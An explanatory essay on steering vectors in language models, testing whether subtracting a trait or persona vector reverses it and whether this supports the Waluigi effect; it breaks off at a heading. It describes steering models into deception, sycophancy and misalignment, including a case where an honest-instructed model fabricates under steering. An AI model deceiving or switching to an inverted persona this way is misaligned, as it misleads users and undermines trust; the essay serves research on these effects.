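# What reversing a trait or persona vector shows about opposite characters in language models

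## The claim that a good character makes its opposite easy to reach

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it writes, to change how it behaves. Researchers have made them for traits like honesty, sycophancy and evil. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, while subtracting it weakens the trait and sometimes brings out the opposite one. The Waluigi effect is the claim that training a language model to play a good character makes the opposite character easier to bring out. It is named after the malicious counterpart of the hero Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. Getting from the subtraction results to the Waluigi effect takes several more steps, which some readers skip when they treat the results as evidence for it.

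### Steering, traits and personas

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next token using a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, the list has 1,600 entries. Each layer reads from a running activation, called the residual stream, and adds to it. The final state of the residual stream determines the prediction.

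A list of 1,600 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, which is why researchers speak of directions. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made a direction out of two words. They ran a model on "Love", ran it on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. Then they added the difference while the model was continuing some other text:

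new activation = old activation + c × (love − hate)

The coefficient c sets how strongly the vector steers the model. Without the vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

A negative coefficient c subtracts the vector, which is equivalent to swapping the two words. Turner and colleagues also steered film reviews in both directions. Llama 3 continued negative reviews positively 67% of the time with steering and 42% without it. It continued positive reviews negatively 27% of the time with steering and 14% without it. Steering made the text less fluent in both directions.

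Love and hate are moods. A trait is a more lasting disposition, such as honesty, and a persona is a whole character with many traits. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, when it learns to predict text. Post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, then elicits and refines one of them, the helpful default Assistant that a chatbot plays unless asked for another character. Characters have directions too, at least roughly. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extracted directions for a range of character types in several models, and the leading component of the resulting space measures how much a model is operating in its default Assistant mode.

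### Nardo's claim

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong on 3 March 2023, Cleo Nardo argued that training a model to satisfy a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite of that property. Nardo's example is a chatbot, Bob, whose prompt has him denounce croissants. The dialogue fits a Bob who sincerely hates croissants, but it also fits one who secretly loves them and lies because he fears the police. Nardo calls the sincere Bob a luigi and the pretender a waluigi, and argues that the model's output is a blend of both.

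Two of Nardo's arguments are that, in the text models learn from, rules tend to appear where people break them and stories with a hero tend to have a villain. Reversing a vector tests neither. Nardo's remaining argument does look like a claim about vectors. It treats a character as a list of traits, each with a valence, a signed number for how much of the trait the character has. In Nardo's partial list for ChatGPT, politeness is +0.8, being smart is +0.3, liberal politics is +0.4, deceit is −0.2 and racism is −0.7. Nardo argues that nearly all the information needed to specify a character is in the traits, because "polite" and "deceitful" are complicated concepts while a sign is a single bit. Once the luigi has been specified, specifying the waluigi therefore requires only some sign changes.

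Nardo writes this as K(waluigi | luigi) ≪ K(waluigi). K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. The inequality means that turning a luigi into a waluigi takes a much shorter program than producing a waluigi from scratch.

Nardo suspects that program length is the wrong measure for what happens inside a model, and that improbability, −log₂ P(X), is a better one, where P(X) is the probability the model assigns to character X. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a LessWrong reply from September 2023, argues that this version has a limit. A model trained on a large body of human writing has already learned both "kind" and "unkind", and a plain request will get either, so eliciting kindness first doesn't make unkindness any easier to reach. The effect should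 then fail for simple traits that the training text already covers and hold, if at all, for elaborate characters that took a lot of work to specify. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to support the claim with steering results, since honesty, sycophancy and evil are simple traits in this sense.

### The inference from steering

*Paper Review*, a Substack essay on emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad data), makes almost the whole inference. Its author rates Luigi on a scale from −1 to +1, giving him +0.999 for moustache quality, +0.9 for love of green, +0.7 for goodness and −0.8 for bravery. Learning these numbers takes a lot of training, but multiplying them by −1 to get Waluigi takes none. In a footnote, the author concedes that real vectors are much less tidy and that no single number in a model stands for moustache quality.

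A commenter on the LessWrong post *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* applies the same reasoning to experiments, and guesses that Qwen, a Chinese model, associates the word "human" with aligned goals. If so, the negative of a vector for human evaluation would be "sort of the opposite persona vector" and would bring out misalignment.

Laid out in steps, the inference is:

1. A trait is a direction in the model's activations.
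2. Reversing the direction reverses the trait.
3. A persona is a bundle of traits, each with a sign.
4. Reversing all the signs therefore produces the inverted persona.
5. So a model that plays the good persona is near the inverted one.

The idea that traits are directions has decent support. Turner and colleagues hypothesise that a love–hate direction stays roughly the same across a broad class of inputs, and their steering results show that the model uses it, at least in the contexts they tried. Whether reversing a direction reverses the trait is a separate empirical question. Subtracting an honesty vector could produce a model that lies or one that merely lacks honesty. The argument would fail in the second case, because a character without its virtues does not necessarily have the matching vices.

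Treating a persona as a bundle of signs also has a difficulty, because flipping every sign changes more than the character's morals. Flipping them all in Nardo's profile of ChatGPT makes it rude, racist and deceitful, but also less smart. The same operation makes the Luigi of *Paper Review* brave and gives him a terrible moustache. The evil twin that the essay warns about has all the hero's power, with only the moral compass reversed. To get that character, somebody has to specify which signs to flip. This still takes little information, at most one bit per trait, but it is no longer multiplication by −1.

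A model under a reversed vector also differs from a waluigi as Nardo describes it. Nardo's Bob talks exactly like a croissant-hater until he rebels, and Nardo describes him as rebellious more than evil. The model under a reversed vector shows the opposite trait openly, if at all. Researchers who see this learn something about an openly inverted character but very little about a concealed one.

### What "near" can mean

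The claim that the inverted persona is near could mean that it is a short distance from the original, that it is easy to describe, or that it takes little effort to reach. A persona can be near in one of these senses but not in another.

One sense of "easy to reach" is distance. Two personas are close in this sense if the model's activations while it plays one are close to its activations while it plays the other. Nardo's profile illustrates why easy sign changes don't make two characters close. If the five valences are treated as coordinates, flipping "deceitful" alone moves the character 0.4 units, while flipping all five moves it about 2.4 units, farther than any other combination of flips. Activations are not trait profiles, so testing the claim requires recording activations for the good persona, the inverted persona and a range of unrelated ones. The claim would be supported if the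 inverted persona were closer to the good one than the unrelated personas were.

Nardo's inequality is about description length, and "flip all the signs" is a very short description. An opposite can be far away yet easy to specify, as the South Pole is for someone at the North Pole. A reversed vector is the right kind of evidence for nearness in description, but it would have to pass two tests. The reversal would have to carry over to the whole character, including traits that played no part in making the vector. It would also have to make the opposite character easier to specify than other characters. If adding a single vector can also turn the model into an unrelated character, such as a pirate, then reversing the sign does little to shorten the description.

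Developers worry that a short prompt or a little further training could turn the good persona into the inverted one. *Paper Review* makes the bold prediction that a model might turn into Waluigi more easily than into a Luigi who merely lies. The distance measure would suggest the reverse, since flipping one trait is a smaller change than flipping all of them. Settling this requires counting the words of prompt or the training examples needed to reach the inverted persona, and comparing that with the number needed to reach a partly bad persona or an unrelated one.

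Steering is also a push, but ordinary users cannot apply it because companies that sell access to models generally do not expose activations, as Turner and colleagues point out. They also suspect that steering can reach behaviour that prompts cannot. In their example, a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may contain the mechanisms for both eloquence and mathematics, yet there may be no prompt that gets eloquent mathematics out of it, because nothing in its training text was both. Steering might activate the two together. If they are right, getting a model to some character with a vector is weak evidence that a prompt would do the same.

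### Easier than before

Nardo claims that the opposite of a good property is easier to elicit once training has instilled that property. A vector taken from one finished model can't test this, because it only describes the model after training. Suppose that subtracting an honesty vector makes a chatbot lie. The base model, the text predictor that developers started from, might have lied after a much smaller push. Training would then have made lying harder to elicit, but the result from the chatbot would be the same. A proper test applies the same kind of push for the same trait to the model before and after training, and checks whether the push needed has shrunk.

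Nardo's inequality compares two descriptions of a waluigi, one that starts from a luigi and one that starts from nothing, so it doesn't supply the comparison either. Applying it to training requires two further assumptions: that training puts in place a luigi which a later user can invert, and that the model had no such starting point before. Marks and colleagues give some reason to doubt the second assumption. If the characters date from pre-training, the base model already had heroes and villains, and finding a villain in the finished model is not evidence that post-training made it easier to reach.

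The forum's wiki entry, *Waluigi Effect*, last edited in July 2023, leaves out this comparison. Its definition is only that models "can be easily prompted to switch" to a diametrically opposite personality. Prompting one finished model could confirm that the switch is easy, but it would not show whether training had anything to do with it.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) give a formal result in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat a model as a weighted combination of component personas, each a probability distribution over outputs. Up to a constant, the model's log-probability for an output is the weighted sum of the components' log-probabilities. Suppose the weight of the Luigi component rises by δ, while the model's log-probabilities as a whole shift by no more than ε. Let ‖v‖ be the size of Luigi's own pull on the log-probabilities. If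 ε is smaller than δ‖v‖ (leaving aside a small error term), and the other components that pull Luigi's way keep their weight, then the weight on components that pull against Luigi must rise to offset the change.

This theorem depends heavily on the requirement that the model barely change, but developers run post-training to change how a model behaves. If behaviour shifts by as much as the extra Luigi weight implies, nothing needs cancelling and the theorem does not guarantee a Waluigi. Other benign components could also shrink to offset the extra weight. In a model whose outputs have hardly changed, a heavier Waluigi component does not necessarily make a Waluigi easier for users to elicit. Lee and colleagues present the result as a theoretical baseline and add that their components need not correspond to any persona or circuit in a trained model, so reversing a steering vector can neither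 confirm nor refute the theorem.

### Many ways to be the opposite

Two weeks after Nardo's essay, a LessWrong user replied that a misbehaving ChatGPT is not exactly the opposite of a helpful one. It could say nothing, produce gibberish, contradict everything or lie strategically, and these behaviors have little in common except that they fail to help.

The same user still thought the pair could be useful. If one could locate luigi and waluigi in a space of behaviours, one could nudge the model in the direction luigi − waluigi. Whenever a sentence drifted the other way, the system could back up and try again. The user proposed this subtraction, which has the same form as love minus hate, some months before Turner and colleagues' paper. The user expected trouble from overshooting, such as an assistant so polite that it no longer answers the question, and from any bad qualities that happened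 to lie on luigi's side of the difference.

However, the objection is a problem for the proposal, because if helpfulness has four opposites, there are four directions to steer along. Helpful minus gibberish is mostly a direction for fluency, while helpful minus strategic lying is closer to one for honesty. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* makes the more general point that a character's opposite depends on the axis someone picks. A Christian preacher's opposite could be a Satanist, an atheist, a nihilist or a scientist, and Gandalf's could be Saruman or Sauron. Some properties have no natural opposite. For a chatbot that answers every query with "plant :3", the best opposite the post offers is a chatbot that doesn't.

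So the meaning of a negative coefficient depends on what researchers chose as the opposite pole when they constructed the vector. For example, in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), a positive coefficient on the Assistant Axis moves a model towards the assistant pole. A negative one moves it towards role-playing, which includes villains and every other part the model can play.

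## How a trait vector is made and what its minus sign refers to

Many recent trait vectors come from a recipe that Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Turner and colleagues made their love–hate vector by comparing two words, while this recipe compares two sets of complete answers, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The contents of the second set determine what subtracting the vector can mean.

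### The recipe

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied the recipe to the Big Five, the dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They made ten vectors, one for each end of each dimension, so "outgoing" and "solitary" have separate vectors.

Each vector starts as a short description of the trait. A large language model uses the description to write five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions given to a chatbot before a conversation), forty questions that should bring out the trait, and a scoring guide. In each pair, one prompt encourages the trait and the other discourages it. For the trait "consistent", the encouraging prompt tells the model to prioritise traditional and established methods. One of the questions for this trait is how a teacher should design the curriculum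 for the coming school year. Half of the questions are for making the vector and half are for testing it.

How well the vectors work depends somewhat on which model writes the prompts. They scored 9.60 out of 10 on a personality benchmark when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts, and 8.93 when Qwen2.5-1B, a far smaller model, wrote them.

The model to be steered then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. It doesn't always follow the prompt, so another language model grades each answer from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (trait strong). Angell, Singhal and colleagues made vectors for sycophancy and hallucination in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They kept answers from the encouraging prompt that scored at least 50 and answers from the other prompt that scored below 50, then discarded any that scored below 50 for coherence. *Persona Vectors in Games*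 (2026), which builds an altruism vector, uses the same cut-off for the trait but keeps a pair of answers only if both pass.

The researchers next average the model's activations over all the tokens of each surviving answer. According to *SYNC* (2026), they do this because a persona belongs to the whole response rather than to any single token. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) instead takes the activation at the last token of short matched sentences. *Persona Matters* (2026) describes three options (the average over the prompt, the average over the answer, and the last token of the prompt) and reports experiments with the second.

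Each answer is now a single list of numbers at each layer. The trait vector for a layer is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the averaged activation of an answer that shows the trait, and h⁻ is the averaged activation of an answer from the other set. Steering then works as it did with love and hate, with α as the coefficient:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers also have to choose a layer. Feng and colleagues tried five layers of Qwen2.5-7B with α = 1. The average trait score was 50.5 at layer 5, rose to 71.4 at layer 20 and fell to 56.7 at layer 25, so they steered at layer 20.

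According to *SYNC*, the subtraction cancels what the paired answers have in common and leaves the persona direction. The shared part does cancel, but the remainder is the persona direction only if the answers differ only in persona. If the traditional answers also tend to be longer, the vector will partly represent length. This is why *Persona Non Grata* matches the 200 sentence pairs for each trait on length, topic and syntax. Chen and colleagues' method pairs answers to the same question but doesn't match them on length or tone.

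### Opposition that comes from the arithmetic

Swapping the two sets of answers flips the sign of the vector:

mean(h⁻) − mean(h⁺) = −v

Subtracting the average activations for one set of text from those for another always gives a line with two ends, so finding such a line isn't a discovery about the model. For example, someone could subtract the average for answers about tax law from the average for answers about cats. Adding the resulting vector would push activations towards cats, and subtracting it would push them towards tax law, but this wouldn't show that the model treats the two as opposites.

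Researchers can discover something by steering a model along a trait vector, because the arithmetic that produces the vector doesn't guarantee that it will work on questions other than those used to make it, or that the model will still write sensible text when steered far.

Subtracting the average of a larger group also creates opposites. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) starts with one vector for each of 30 colours and subtracts the mean of all 30. It counts two colours as opposed if the cosine similarity of their vectors is −0.10 or lower. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones, and −1 for exact opposites.) There were 164 eligible opposed pairs and 70 aligned ones, although colours don't have opposites the way honesty does.

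Part of the reason is that vectors add up to zero once you subtract their mean, so they can't all point the same way. If n such vectors have equal length, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(n − 1). For 30 colours this is a small bias of about −0.03, but for a group of two it is −1. So if researchers measure two sets of answers from the midpoint between them, their vectors will be exact opposites whatever the answers are about.

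### What the negative examples contain

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, illustrate the main choice with film reviews. One can compare "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful", or with "This film lasts two hours". The first comparison is a bipolar contrast, between a trait and its opposite. The second is a unipolar contrast, between a trait and its absence. If μ₊, μ₋ and μ₀ are the average activations for the positive, negative and neutral examples, the two vectors are:

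bipolar: μ₊ − μ₋

unipolar: μ₊ − μ₀

These terms are not standard. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by much of the same team, describes methods that subtract one pole from the other as "inherently unipolar" because they produce a single direction. It is safer to check what the negative examples were than to rely on the label.

| Source | Vectors for | Negative examples | Subtracting points towards |
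|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | "consistent" | answers that favour novel, unconventional methods | inventiveness |
| *Persona Matters* | seven traits relevant to education | answers to a prompt that elicits the opposite | the opposite trait |
| *Persona Non Grata* | the Big Five | sentences that show the low end | the low end |
| Lu and colleagues | 240 character traits | answers to a prompt designed to suppress the trait | absence or the opposite, depending on the prompt |
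| Angell and colleagues | sycophancy, hallucination | answers to a prompt to be helpful | ordinary helpful answers |
| *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* | 30 colours | the average of all 30 | a blend of the other colours |

In one of the questions that Angell and colleagues use to test for sycophancy, the user declares that nine-to-five work schedules are outdated and asks whether the model agrees. A sycophantic answer says that many people share the user's opinion, while an answer that scores 0 for sycophancy offers arguments for and against. Since the negative prompt only tells the model to be helpful, subtracting the sycophancy vector points towards balanced answers rather than contempt for the user, which is also an opposite of sycophancy. Angell and colleagues wanted a model that misbehaves more often, so they used only coefficients of zero or above and never subtracted the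 vector. Anyone who did subtract it and got a hostile model would have pushed the model beyond what the negative examples cover.

The judge's scores don't show whether a vector contrasts a trait with its opposite or only with its absence, because a score of 0 means only that the trait is absent. An answer that weighs both sides and an answer that insults the user would both score about 0 for sycophancy. Lu and colleagues' filter, which kept a trait if at least ten of its pairs had scores 50 or more points apart, has the same limitation. Even when the negative prompt calls for the opposite trait, passing the filter shows only that the resulting answers have little of the original one.

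A group average is a third kind of reference. If researchers made a vector for joy by subtracting the average of all emotions, the minus sign would refer to a mixture of fear, boredom, pride, sadness and everything else on their list. Subtracting the vector might produce sadness, but only if sadness lies on the opposite side of that mixture from joy.

### The two contrasts in numbers

A small example with two dimensions makes the difference clearer. Suppose that the first coordinate measures how favourable a film review is, and the second how opinionated it is. Let the averages be:

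- positive reviews: μ₊ = (4, 3)
- negative reviews: μ₋ = (−2, 3)
- neutral descriptions: μ₀ = (0, 0)

Praise and condemnation are equally opinionated here, while neutral text has no opinion at all.

The bipolar vector is (4, 3) − (−2, 3) = (6, 0). The opinionated part cancels because both poles have the same amount of it. Subtracting the vector from μ₊ gives (−2, 3), which is μ₋. This works for any numbers, since μ₊ − (μ₊ − μ₋) = μ₋.

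The unipolar vector is (4, 3) − (0, 0) = (4, 3), which keeps the opinionated part. Subtracting it from μ₊ gives μ₀, so a positive review becomes a neutral description, which removes the trait rather than reversing it. Subtracting it from μ₀ gives (−4, −3), which is unfavourable but also less opinionated than text with no opinion. This point is about 6.3 from μ₋, while μ₀ is only 3.6 from it. Subtracting any amount of the vector from μ₀ moves the result farther from the negative reviews.

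Subtracting the bipolar vector can also miss μ₋. Subtracting all of it from μ₀ gives (−6, 0), which is 5.0 from μ₋. Subtracting a third of it gives (−2, 0), which is 3.0 away and slightly closer than μ₀. The result therefore depends on where the model starts. When Feng and colleagues tested Qwen without steering, it scored 96.1 for calm and 63.3 for inventive. Its ordinary answers are already near the calm end, so a full subtraction can move them a long way before overshooting, but not as far on inventiveness.

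Real unipolar vectors seem to contain a lot besides the trait's polarity. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues pushed activations the same distance along unipolar and bipolar vectors for sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression, then used a classifier to measure how far the activations had moved between the poles. Averaged over five models, the bipolar vector moved the classifier's reading by 0.294 standardised units and the unipolar vector by 0.055, about 19% as much. In the film example the unipolar vector would have done 80% as well as the bipolar one, so the example probably understates how much else real unipolar vectors contain.

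### Extracting each pole separately

There is a way to find out whether a model represents two traits as opposites without assuming it in advance. Researchers would collect three sets of answers (honest, dishonest and neutral, say) and make two unipolar vectors:

u₊ = μ₊ − μ₀

u₋ = μ₋ − μ₀

Then they would compute the cosine between u₊ and u₋. If it is near −1, becoming dishonest is the reverse of becoming honest. If it is near 0, the two are separate changes, and subtracting the honesty vector from a neutral model won't make it dishonest. If it is well above 0, both poles differ from neutral text in much the same way. In the film example the cosine is 0.06, even though the two ends of the bipolar vector are exact opposites.

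The neutral set's average, μ₀, can't be the midpoint of the two poles, since that guarantees a cosine of −1. Using one neutral set for both vectors also biases their cosine upwards, because both vectors contain −μ₀. If the three averages are unrelated, so that they are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is +0.5, not 0. A good test would compare the cosine for supposed opposites with the cosines for unrelated traits measured from the same neutral set. A result near −1 would be convincing, because the shared neutral set pushes the cosine upwards.

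How well a trait vector generalises also depends on the content of the neutral text. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote several versions of each sentence to test this. For depression, "My usual hobbies have lost all their appeal" can be set against ordinary functioning ("interest me about as much as before"), an explicit denial, or flourishing ("fill me with excitement and delight"). They fitted a vector on some topics and measured what share of the same contrast's squared length on other topics lay along it. With the same positive examples, the share on Gemma-2-2B was 22% for flourishing, 30% for ordinary functioning and 68% for explicit denial.

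When left-wing political sentences were contrasted with right-wing ones, only 2% to 33% of the difference on new topics lay along the vector, depending on the model. The share was 57% to 65% when they were contrasted with neutral descriptions. What carries over between topics in the left-minus-neutral vector must largely cancel when right is subtracted from left, so right-wing sentences have it too.

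It could be something about having a political opinion, or it could be the wording, since the left and right sentences about health insurance both contain "I favor" and the neutral one doesn't. Either way, the negative of the left-minus-neutral vector is a poor guide to the political right. These sentences would be good material for the separate-pole test because they include both poles and two kinds of neutral text for every political topic.

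### Published comparisons of opposite traits

In the PERSONA paper, Feng and colleagues ran what at first looks like such a test. They computed the cosine between every pair of their ten vectors and found strongly negative values for opposing pairs such as outgoing and solitary. They took this as confirmation that the traits are opposites.

However, the opposition may come from the prompts. In the paper's printed example, the negative prompt for "consistent" tells the model to prioritise innovative and novel approaches and to avoid traditional ones. This is close to the paper's definition of "inventive", the other end of the same dimension. If the negative prompt for "inventive" likewise calls for traditional answers, the two vectors compare the same two kinds of answer in opposite orders.

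To see how much this could matter, suppose that inventiveness and consistency were completely unrelated in the model: perpendicular when measured from neutral text, and equally strong. The cosine between their vectors would depend only on how the researchers made them:

- Both against neutral text: 0.
- One against neutral text and the other against its opposite: −0.71.
- Each against the other: −1.

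So the recipe would produce a strongly negative cosine even if the model didn't treat the traits as opposites. The matrix is still a partial check on reliability, because it indicates that two separately written sets of prompts produced roughly the same line. The printed example covers one of the ten vectors, and the negative prompts for the other nine may be milder.

It is harder to explain the cosines between traits from different dimensions by pointing to the prompts. Calm and dependable have a cosine of +0.75, and outgoing and careless have +0.64. Feng and colleagues attribute these to associations and stereotypes in the training text. Calm and careless have a cosine of −0.71, although carelessness isn't the opposite of calm, so a large negative cosine doesn't show that two traits are opposites. Nervous and careless have +0.60. If the nervous vector were the exact reverse of the calm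 vector, its cosine with careless would be +0.71, so nervous and calm aren't exact opposites even in this matrix.

*Persona Non Grata* gets the low end of each Big Five trait by multiplying the high-end vector by −1, so it doesn't test for opposition either. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compares seven different traits. Honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) tend to have negative cosines with sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. The pattern is clearest on Gemma and weakest on Qwen. This is some evidence that models keep good and bad traits apart, but honesty and power-seeking are not two ends of one trait. The negative examples could also contribute to the negative cosines, for instance if the answers that count as non-sycophantic are also the honest ones.

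Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied behaviour instead of vectors. They used prompts and training to push three models towards 24 traits, one at a time, and had a judge model score the results on all the other traits too. Because this method doesn't subtract vectors, the arithmetic can't create an opposition between traits.

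Predictions based on how traits correlate in people only loosely matched the effects of fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of about 0.32. For example, training for cooperation made models less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests, the reverse of the human pattern. So the names of two traits don't reliably indicate whether they will be opposed in a model's behaviour. These scores measure only behaviour, so they don't show whether the corresponding directions inside the model are opposite.

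Hunter and colleagues also trained models towards the low end of seven traits. For each of these traits, someone could measure how the activations of the high and low versions shifted from the original model and compute the cosine between the two shifts. This would be very close to the separate-pole test. The comparison would have to account for what they call drift, the changes that appear whatever the target trait is, because drift would push both shifts in the same direction.

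### Choosing the sign afterwards

With a difference of means, the labels fix the sign: the vector points from the negative examples to the positive ones. Some researchers use principal component analysis instead, which finds the line along which data vary most. It is the default in Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025), *Dialz*, a Python toolkit for making steering vectors. The toolkit stacks the differences between paired examples as the rows of a matrix X and looks for the vector w of length 1 that makes this quantity largest:

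‖Xw‖²

Each entry of Xw measures how far one difference extends along w. Replacing w with −w changes the sign of every entry but leaves the squares the same, so w and −w are equally good. The method finds a line but doesn't determine which end represents the trait. Somebody has to decide that afterwards, for example by checking which end the positive examples fall on.

The line may represent something other than the trait. *TOPol* (2025), which looks for axes of opposition within a topic, reports that the directions of greatest variation in a topic's text are usually not the sentiment axis. Applying the analysis to differences between paired examples, as *Dialz* does, reduces this risk because the subtraction removes whatever the pair shares.

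In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) chose the sign by testing how steering changed the model's output. They made Big Five vectors from thousands of texts that scored high or low on each trait, and used principal components to reduce the five vectors to a smaller shared space. Then they steered gently in both directions on neutral prompts and picked the sign that changed the model's next-token predictions more. The larger change could easily be towards the wrong end of the trait, so they also checked the sign on labelled prompts. For instance, if the "positive" direction for extraversion didn't make the model more talkative, they flipped it.

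The vectors already had a sign before they were projected, because each was computed as the mean for texts high in the trait minus the mean for texts low in it. Projecting a vector into a smaller space can't turn it by more than 90 degrees, so projection can't reverse its direction. If the check showed that a vector needed flipping, the cause would be a mismatch between the labels and the model's behaviour, not the arbitrary sign of principal components.

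When researchers choose a vector's sign by checking which direction strengthens a trait, such as talkativeness, they learn little from later finding that adding the vector strengthens that trait. They still have to test subtraction, which could weaken the trait, leave it unchanged or damage the text.

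## What subtracting a trait vector does to behaviour

Subtracting a trait vector has four possible outcomes. The model may show the opposite trait (reversal), stop showing the trait (removal), or show a different, unintended trait, or its text may become incoherent. Only reversal can support the inference to the Waluigi effect.

The coefficients in the experiments below range from −0.05 to −2,000. Papers scale their vectors differently, and activations are larger in some models than in others, so −2,000 in one paper isn't necessarily stronger than −1 in another.

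### Reversal

The sign of a steering vector controls sentiment well. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, with a bipolar sentiment vector (positive minus negative) and with its reverse. A classifier compared each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same prompt. The win ratio is the share of prompts on which steering made the answer more positive if the prompt was positive, or more negative if it was negative.

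| | Win ratio on positive prompts | Win ratio on negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Vector added | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Vector subtracted | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Reversing the sign reverses the pattern almost exactly. However, the win ratio counts every shift equally, regardless of size. A glowing answer that becomes lukewarm counts as much as one that becomes hostile, so these numbers don't show that the text reached the opposite pole. Turner and colleagues' film-review experiment comes closer, although most of the positive reviews still didn't get a negative continuation.

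A similar vector affects what models choose as well as what they write. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, built the vector by contrasting passages about pleasant states, such as contentment and relief, with passages about unpleasant ones, such as distress and dread. Seven open-weight models then wrote about two places with meaningless names like "Zone K7", and were steered only during the turns about one of them. More positive steering made a model write more pleasantly about that zone and made it more likely to choose the zone later, with the steering off.

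A model might avoid a zone only because it has read the gloomy description it wrote. To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser had the models write everything without steering, then applied the vector only while the models reprocessed the finished text. The text was therefore the same at every dose, but the choice still depended on the dose in five of the seven models. Random directions had much smaller effects. Positive and negative doses didn't have entirely opposite effects. When OLMo-2-32B could control the steering, it regularly removed a negative dose but didn't tend to add a positive one.

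Reversing a vector's sign also changes personality traits, though less dependably. *The Steerable Self* compares ways of pushing small Llama models towards the high and low ends of the Big Five. Adding a difference-of-means vector gave the most consistent results in both directions, and raised average judge scores by about 25% at the best layer. Ablation, which removes the activations' component along a direction, had no reliable effect. Ablation only reduces that component to zero, while subtraction can push it past zero. If only subtraction produces low-trait behaviour, that behaviour probably comes from pushing activations towards the opposite pole rather than just removing the trait.

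*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) made a model choose between statements from the two ends of a trait, such as "I have little to say" for low extraversion. As the coefficient changed, the model's choices moved in steps from one extreme to the other. The forced choice weakens this as evidence of reversal, because the model had no option that merely lacked the trait. The prompt could also override the vector. When it briefly described an extroverted person, the model answered as an extrovert at every coefficient.

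Altruism was harder to reverse. *Persona Vectors in Games* tested Qwen 2.5-7B on economic games with coefficients from −5 to 5. The negative examples for its altruism vector came from prompts that call for self-interest, so subtracting the vector should push the model towards selfishness. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give away. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at a coefficient of 3. Subtracting the vector made it slightly more selfish at coefficients down to −2, but below −2 its offers rose again, in both this game and the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject the split.

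The model's reasoning shifted in the expected direction. The word "utility" appeared 0.2 times per Dictator Game answer without steering and 1.5 times at a coefficient of −3, so the model argued more like a payoff-maximiser while giving away more money. *Persona Vectors in Games* suggests that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. A floor effect could explain part of the result, since an offer of $15 can fall by only $15 but can rise by $85. It could also help explain the rise at strong negative coefficients, where answers became less coherent, because errors that start from a low offer will mostly raise it.

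Results for forgiveness depended on the game and the measure. Subtracting the forgiveness vector strongly affected a judge model's forgiveness ratings in the Trust Game, where the tested model decides how much to invest with another player. It barely changed the ratings when the tested model picked a partner, and it raised them in some versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Adding the vector wasn't reliable either. In the Trust Game, it made the model talk about rebuilding confidence but send only about $30. The judge rated this as highly forgiving, although the sum was smaller than before.

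Honesty is the trait that matters most for the Waluigi argument. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) notes that Zou and colleagues extracted honesty directions in 2023, in the paper that introduced representation engineering, the study and control of models through their activations. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that honesty rises with the coefficient of an honesty vector and reaches 60% at +1.0, but this is evidence only about adding the vector, not subtracting it.

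Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested both signs on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The vector points from honest to deceptive answers, so adding it is the same as subtracting honesty. Each prompt contained a scenario, a true fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to deceive or to be honest, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for making things up and for leaving things out. These are the scores with the vector made from instructed deception:

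| Starting point | Steering | Making things up | Leaving things out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to deceive | −1.0 | 92.8 → 6.9 | 80.2 → 14.3 |
| Told to be honest | +1.0 | 0.0 → 78.3 | 1.1 → 82.1 |
| Incentive only | −1.0 | 6.2 → 1.3 | 49.7 → 17.4 |
| Incentive only | +1.0 | 6.2 → 84.8 | 49.7 → 75.5 |

The second row is the clearest reversal in this literature. A model instructed to be honest made things up when steered away from honesty, rather than just becoming vague. The effect depends at least partly on the vector's content. In scenarios where the model had made something up unprompted, subtracting the vector turned 96.6% of the answers honest, compared with 35% for random vectors with the same coefficient. The sample is small (96.6% fits 28 out of 29), and 35% is high for random vectors. Coefficients beyond ±1.0 damaged the text.

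### Removal

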